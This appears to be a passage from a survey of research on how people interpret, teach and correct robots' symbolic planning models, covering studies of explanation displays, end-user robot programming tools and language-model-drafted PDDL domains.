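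The accuracy of the answers therefore depends on the predicates and the recorded states. For example, if the robot has never been near the door with the light off, the program will leave the light out of its answer even if the light matters. A description that fits every record may also fail to explain the controller's behavior, since the controller may be reacting to something else, such as the red light on the lock.

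Hayes and Shah demonstrated the method on three controllers: one written by hand, one that learned a table of values by trial and error, and one that used a deep neural network. Sreedharan and colleagues cite the work as an example of translating a policy into terms a user can understand. Hayes and Shah intended the answers to help non-experts diagnose faults, but they offer only these demonstrations as evidence and did not run an experiment to measure people's understanding.

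### Explaining a grip through actions or through forces

Cameras barely show some of what a robot does, such as pushing down on a safety cap while twisting it to open a medicine bottle. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, used 64 human demonstrations to train a two-armed Baxter robot to open medicine bottles. The demonstrators wore a glove with 26 force sensors and opened three bottles: one with no lock, one that needed pushing and one that needed pinching.

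The robot combines two learned models. The symbolic one is a grammar, a set of rules for which sequences of actions, such as grasping, pushing, twisting and pulling, are likely to open a bottle. The other is a neural network that predicts the next action from the forces on the gripper. At each step, the robot chooses the action that best fits both the sequence so far and the current forces. It performed much better with both models than with either alone.

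The researchers then tested which explanations help people. Each of five groups watched two recordings of the robot opening bottles. One group saw only the video, and the others also saw one of the following:

- the symbolic planner's sequence of actions, updated as the robot worked;
- a picture of the gripper coloured from green to red according to force;
- both of these displays;
- a text summary of the key actions.

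Everyone then rated how far they trusted the robot to open a bottle. Afterwards they watched new recordings without any explanation and predicted the robot's next action after each segment, choosing from eight options. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Group | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 71.7 (16.8) | 48.1% (17.6) |
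| Forces | 75.7 (16.2) | 54.1% (23.1) |
| Text summary | 70.1 (22.7) | 59.3% (21.8) |
| Actions | 81.9 (17.4) | 64.1% (22.8) |
| Actions and forces | 82.6 (17.5) | 64.4% (20.2) |

Random guessing would give 12.5 per cent correct predictions, so even the group with no explanation learned a good deal from watching. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that live displays of the robot's internal decisions build more trust than a text summary does. The added trust seems to depend on showing the actions, since the group that saw only forces trusted the robot less than the groups that saw actions. Showing forces as well as actions made almost no difference to people, although the robot needed both to perform well.

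The text summary is another example of ratings not matching predictive accuracy. People who read it trusted the robot slightly less than people who had seen no explanation, but their predictions were 11 percentage points more accurate.

The prediction test probably favoured the symbolic display, because most of the test's eight options were names of actions, such as pushing or twisting the cap. People who had watched those names on the screen had already practised the task, whereas those shown colours had to translate them into actions first. If people had been asked to predict how hard the robot would press, seeing the forces might have helped more. The names were also easy to understand because people had chosen them. The robot learned the order of the actions from labelled demonstrations, but the researchers designed the individual actions by hand.

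### When "PickUp" fills the only hand

Even a familiar name like "pick up" can mislead people about a robot's plan. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) describes a program that turns a robot's map of a real scene into a simulation, with a 3D model of each object and a list of what the robot can do with it. The program can run a plan in the simulation before the real robot tries it. If a precondition is false, the plan stops with an error message.

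The researchers asked 93 people to predict whether plans would succeed. For comparison, people saw an ordinary picture of the scene along with either a video of the plan running in the simulation or a video of the scanned scene from several angles. Some questions were about plans that ran to the end but might leave the objects in the wrong arrangement, such as a tower of blocks in the wrong order. Others were about plans that failed along the way because a precondition was false.

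The simulation significantly improved accuracy for plans with a false precondition, by up to 18 per cent on average. Accuracy also rose for the other plans, but not significantly. Gauthier and colleagues had expected a large effect for plans with a false precondition because the simulation can display the error message. To that extent, the result shows that people believe a message that the plan has failed. The questions were also unbalanced, because only one of the five plans they describe succeeds. A person who always predicted failure would have been right 80 per cent of the time.

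The most interesting result for readers of symbols concerns a robot that has to put a mug in a fridge. Two of its skills have these preconditions:

```
PickupObject:   hand free, object nearby
OpenObject:     hand free, object nearby
```

Most people would pick up the mug, walk to the fridge and open the door with the other hand. The robot has only one arm, so it cannot open the fridge while holding the mug. It has to open the fridge first and then fetch the mug. The participants knew that the robot had one arm, but Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the participants still read "PickUp" as the action of a person with two hands, and that this is why the simulation helped so much with false preconditions.

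They offer this as a hypothesis, and the experiment does not test it directly. People may have understood the name but lost track of what the robot was holding. To separate these explanations, researchers could show two groups the same plans and videos, using the name "PickUp" for one group and "fill the only hand" for the other. If the name is the problem, the second group should make fewer mistakes.

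The language models used as planners in the same study made similar mistakes. When told to put a pepper in a cooler, they failed mainly because of false preconditions, although the prompt specified a single-armed robot. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that the same human bias is the cause, since the models learned from text that people wrote. GPT-5's success rate across the tasks, excluding one that should never succeed, rose from 24 to 88 per cent with up to five rounds of feedback from the simulation. The feedback also included comments from a language model judge, so the simulation's error messages may not account for the whole improvement.

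### Laboratory, online and field evidence

All the experiments on people so far in this section used screens. The closest thing to field evidence is in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), which describes a study in a self-driving car and an online follow-up with 120 people.

| Study | People | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues, rescue robot | 22 giving explanations, 27 judging plans | Maps on a screen |
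| Persiani and Hellström, warehouse robot | 10 | Drawings and written statements on a screen |
| Edmonds and colleagues, bottle-opening robot | Five groups | Videos of a real robot |
| Gauthier and colleagues, household robot | 93 | Videos of simulated plans or scanned scenes |
| Self-driving car, online | 120 | Videos of three real events |
| Self-driving car, in the field | Drivers | The car they were in |

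In the car, the researchers recorded three events in which the driver at first misunderstood why the car had acted as it did. The online participants watched videos of these events, and the researchers compared those who received an explanation with those who did not. The explanations used concepts that people understand, such as a stopped vehicle ahead. Everyone rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken idea from 1 to 7, and a good explanation should lower that rating.

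The researchers chose not to ask whether people agreed with the correct account, because the explanation more or less stated it and people might just have repeated it. This was sensible, but the ratings therefore show only whether people gave up a wrong idea, not whether they replaced it with the right one. The car also ran on a neural network, not a symbolic planner. A field test of model reconciliation would need a robot that estimates what its users know while they work, such as a delivery robot that tells hospital staff about a blocked corridor. It would also need a record of whether the staff then send the robot by a better route or overrule it less often.

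## People who teach robots through symbols

In model reconciliation, a robot corrects a person's model, but people can also correct the robot's model or write parts of it. Researchers can then compare the conditions and goals people specify with what the robot needed, which should reveal more about how people read the symbols than a rating does.

### Teaching Baxter to move blocks

*iRoPro* (Liang, Pellier and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for teaching a Baxter robot new actions without writing code. The user guides the robot's arm through a movement once and saves the important positions. The program then compares the facts that are true before and after the movement. Facts that stopped being true become preconditions, and the changes become effects.

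This rule misses preconditions that stay true throughout the action. Suppose someone demonstrated `open-door` to the corridor robot. The robot is at the door with the right key before and after, and only `locked(door)` stops being true. The program would therefore infer only that the door must be locked, and the planner could produce plans in which the robot opens the door from anywhere without a key. A single demonstration cannot show which unchanged facts matter, so Liang and colleagues rely on the user to add the relevant ones from a menu.

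Before building the full system, they tested whether people could learn the notation. Ten people with little or no programming experience used it to describe a small board with two cubes, a ball and a bowl, and then an action for moving the ball. Sessions lasted 49 minutes on average. Nine people described the complete state in correct syntax, and all ten explained preconditions and effects correctly. Participants had more trouble expressing a condition in the vocabulary provided. Some could say that the robot should place the ball only if it is stackable on the cube, but struggled to write `(stackable ball cube)`.

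In a second experiment, 11 other people taught a real Baxter robot to move an object from one position to another, while the experimenters simulated the unfinished parts of the system. When both positions were occupied, five people expected the robot to take this into account, apparently because they assumed its action model included this common-sense condition, which it did not.

The main experiment used the working system and had 21 participants, eight of whom had no programming experience. After a short introduction and two practice tasks, everyone worked on six more. The researchers left one person out of the results for failing most of the tasks.

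| Task | Main change the user had to make |
|---|---|
| Swap two base blocks | Add the condition "is clear" |
| Stack a cube on a base | Let the action apply to more types of object |
| Stop the robot stacking a cube on a roof | Add the condition "is stackable" |
| Move a roof with the claw gripper | Demonstrate a new action |
| Stack a roof on a cube | Let the action apply to more types of object |
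| Build a house from a base, a cube and a roof | Combine earlier work without guidance |

The remaining 20 people finished every task, in 22 to 60 minutes. People without programming experience took 43.6 minutes on average, and those with a computer science background, who often stopped to explore extra features, took 43.8. At first, people confused an action's parameters, its preconditions and the goal. Fourteen wanted to create a new action for stacking a cube when they only needed to change the types in the old one. Six tried to add intermediate steps to the swap, which the planner would have generated automatically. By the fourth task in the table, everyone could work with little or no help. Still, eight people said they had difficulty with predicates and conditions, and 11 said they disliked assigning conditions most.

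The perfect completion rate is weak evidence of how well people read the schemas, because participants could keep changing their models until the planner returned a correct plan, and a menu offered hints in plain English. Liang and colleagues measured how long this took but did not count the wrong conditions in participants' models, either along the way or at the end.

They also compared people who received the inferred conditions with people who had to enter every condition themselves. The first group tended to leave the robot's suggestions unchanged. The second group took longer to create actions but was faster at later tasks that involved changing them, so the total times were nearly equal (41.0 and 41.4 minutes). The first group had scored slightly higher on a test of the concepts beforehand, so a weaker grasp of planning probably does not explain why they left the suggestions unchanged.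 The pattern needs confirming with new participants, because the researchers added the second group only after noticing that most of the first five participants had left the suggestions alone, and they kept those five in the first group.

### Stating goals and inspecting the plan

*Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) presents Polaris, a tablet program in which users specify goals and a planner chooses the actions. The user draws a chart of checkpoints, each containing facts that should be true at that stage, such as the tray being at the table. An arrow between checkpoints can include a condition that the robot must wait for. A second screen, the Plan Visualizer, shows the planner's actions over a map, and tapping an action shows the state that would follow it.

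The researchers gave 32 people ten minutes to program a robot to help clear up after a dinner. The robot had to bring a dirty cup and plate to the counter, wait while the person washed them and put them on a drying rack, and move them to the cupboard. The wait is easy to forget. Without it, the robot's model still records the cup as being on the counter, and the robot stops when it cannot find the cup there.

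Seventeen of the 32 people had access to the Plan Visualizer. Only 14 people wrote a program that could achieve at least three of the four objectives (each dish clean, and each clean dish in the cupboard), eight with the visualizer and six without. The programs written with it left significantly less work for a person to do by hand (p = 0.017 in a one-sided test), but this was one of three measures of plan quality. The usual correction for three tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0167, which the result just misses.

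People used the visualizer in very different ways:

| Use of the Plan Visualizer | People | Average number of achievable objectives, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked or corrected their program with it | 8 | 3.6 |
| Relied on it but could not fix their errors | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ignored it or barely touched it | 4 | 0.8 |
| Unclear | 3 | 0.7 |

The groups differ greatly, but some difference was inevitable because Porfirio and colleagues sorted people partly by whether they had fixed their errors. People who knew more about robots also wrote better programs (a correlation of 0.45), and they might have done well without the extra screen.

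Two people relied on the visualizer and failed, which suggests that someone can see that a plan is wrong without knowing which goal or condition to change. In interviews, some participants suggested that goals were harder to think about than actions. This fits the iRoPro results, where some people also tried to specify steps that the planner could have supplied.

### How a remark becomes a predicate

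Users of iRoPro and Polaris must use predicates that the designers chose. *INTERPRET* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead builds its predicates from what a person tells the robot. The system starts with a few basic actions, software that measures the positions and sizes of objects, and one example predicate. If the robot then proposes to pick up a coaster, for example, the person might object that it is too large to grasp.

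1. GPT-4 turns the remark into a new predicate, `obj_graspable(a)`, with a description in English. It also records that picking up an object requires this fact, and that the fact is false of the coaster.
2. GPT-4 then writes a Python function to test the predicate, for example by comparing the object's width with the widest opening of the gripper.
3. The program runs the function on the current scene. If the function returns "true" for the coaster, GPT-4 receives the contradiction and rewrites the code.
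4. A learning algorithm groups the robot's successful actions by their effects and searches for schemas with as few preconditions as possible, keeping those that the person mentioned.
5. The program writes the result as PDDL, a standard planner uses it, and the next remark starts the process again.

The third step can correct a misunderstanding of an ordinary word. In one example, the function for "on" required the upper block to lie entirely within the edges of the lower one. After feedback that the red block was on the blue block, GPT-4 changed the function to accept blocks that merely overlap.

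Han and colleagues trained InterPreT on ten simple tasks in each of three simulated domains, then tested it on longer tasks with new objects. It solved 73 per cent of the hardest tests. A language model that wrote control programs without this feedback solved 38 per cent. Another language model, which planned the actions itself using the predicates and schemas InterPreT had learned, solved 68 per cent. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the symbols, and only a little from the standard planner. On a real robot arm, InterPreT solved 40 per cent of the hardest tests. The researchers attribute a severe drop in success in one of the two real domains to failed movements, which became more frequent as tasks got longer.

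The paper presents its method as learning from non-experts, but most of the evidence does not come from them. In simulation, a program apparently generated the feedback from templates that gave a correct reason for each kind of failure. Each training run took 17 to 55 of these messages. To test other wordings, the researchers had ChatGPT write three alternatives for each message in one domain. The system gave some predicates different names, such as `obj_clear` in one run and `no_obj_on_top` in another, and still solved every test. This shows that it tolerates different phrasing, but a real person might also give a vague or mistaken reason. On the real robot arm, a human user typed the feedback, in one training run for each of the two domains.

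InterPreT's predicates take their names from the person's own explanation, whereas predicates invented without human feedback often need interpreting afterwards. InterPreT is good evidence that a machine can learn symbols from human language. It provides almost no evidence that people can read those symbols, because the person only has to judge the robot's proposed actions and never needs to look at a predicate, its code or a schema.

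### Correcting what a language model has drafted

Language models can now draft a planning model from a description in English, which leaves a person to find the mistakes. *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, describes graduate students in AI and robotics working on Termes, a domain about a construction robot. The model-written drafts passed basic validation but often lacked proper preconditions or misused a predicate for the order of items. When the students wrote the PDDL themselves and used the AI to check their grammar, the logic was more complete, but they needed several rounds to pass validation. The students evidently noticed some of the faults in the drafts, but the share they caught can't be determined without a count of the errors in each one.

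A drafted model can be wrong even when its plan looks right. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025) points out that the model can describe a different task and produce the expected plan by coincidence.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets users state requirements without using formal notation. GPT-4 translates the requirements into temporal logic, then back into English for the user to approve. A program then checks whether a proposed plan obeys the rules. In a study with 12 people, the system improved ratings of quality, usability and satisfaction. The ratings don't measure whether people noticed bad translations, and translating back into English may hide them. For example, `wait U arrive` requires that the visitor does arrive, but it would probably come back as "wait until the visitor arrives", which hides that requirement.

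Several other studies let people correct a robot's plan or behaviour but do not measure how well they interpret what it has learned. *SHRIMP* (2026) reports that people felt more in control, and found the system more transparent, when they could inspect and revise a plan's basic steps. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), ten people asked a language model to change a robot's cleaning plan and rated whether each change matched their request. The 20 people in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) watched a robot and commented on its movements in their own words, and a language model paraphrased their comments and stored them for later tasks. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a robot updated its internal features in response to spoken or written corrections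 from 12 people. It learned what they wanted even from imprecise feedback, which suggests that people can improve a robot's internal representation without reading it.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) measured people's trust and how accurately they evaluated plans from a PDDL domain. Explanations from a language model helped people evaluate the plans more accurately but had little effect on trust. Refining the plans showed some potential to raise trust but did not significantly improve accuracy. If the same holds for planning models, a revision may reassure people without helping them find the remaining errors.

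A better measure would be to plant errors in a draft and count how many of them people find. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) does this outside robotics, with AI-written plans for writing tasks. The researchers inserted plausible mistakes, such as unnecessary steps, and also included plans without errors. The error-free plans matter because someone who objects to everything will find every planted mistake. For a PDDL draft, researchers would have to count both the faulty preconditions people fixed and the correct ones they broke.

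### Repairing a condition without understanding the model

Suppose the corridor robot has learned `open-door` from one demonstration, with only one precondition, that the door is locked. It tries to open the door from across the corridor, so the owner adds `at(robot, door)`. Next it arrives without a key, so the owner adds `holding(robot, key)`. The robot now opens the door every time, even though the schema still lacks `fits(key, door)`, because the building has only one key. When a second key appears, the planner may choose the wrong one because it is closer.

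Both of the owner's repairs were correct. The owner made each one after watching a failure, and neither required knowing what the rest of the model allowed. The owner might have misread some of the symbols. In iRoPro, `thin` means that the claw gripper can grasp an object, so a cube counts as thin. Someone who read `thin` in its everyday sense could probably still have finished the experiment, because none of the main solutions involved changing that condition.

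Unnecessary preconditions are harder to discover by watching the robot. They stop the planner from finding plans that would have worked, so the robot may take a longer route or report that a task is impossible, but nothing visibly goes wrong. In *Extracting Verified Action Theories from Informal Specifications via Explanation-Guided Refinement*, Vasileiou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore test the drafted models for each domain on ten tasks that the planner should be able to solve and ten that should be impossible. When a model fails a task, a program identifies a small set of conflicting conditions and effects, and GPT-5.2 revises the model without human help.

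They deliberately added errors to the English descriptions of six domains, at three levels of severity. With these explanations, the drafts eventually passed all 20 tasks in 15 of the 18 cases. When GPT-5.2 was told only which task had failed, the drafts passed all 20 in three cases. In another 12, the resulting models correctly rejected every impossible task but could not solve any of the possible ones.

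The opposite failure occurred in a version of Blocksworld with disguised names. At the two lower levels of severity, both revised models solved all ten of the possible tasks, but one rejected only six of the impossible tasks and the other only three. A user who tried only possible tasks would have found no fault with either model.

Somebody still has to decide which tasks should be impossible, but that person need not read PDDL. A caretaker knows that the robot should not be able to open the door with the wrong key, and could supply that case before a second key arrives. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) compares detailed feedback from plan validation with simple feedback about landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every successful plan, such as the robot holding the key. The simple feedback could improve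 a draft as much as the detailed feedback, and the paper presents this as a way to make the technique accessible to non-experts. A caretaker who knows the building could probably name a landmark without knowing what any schema does.
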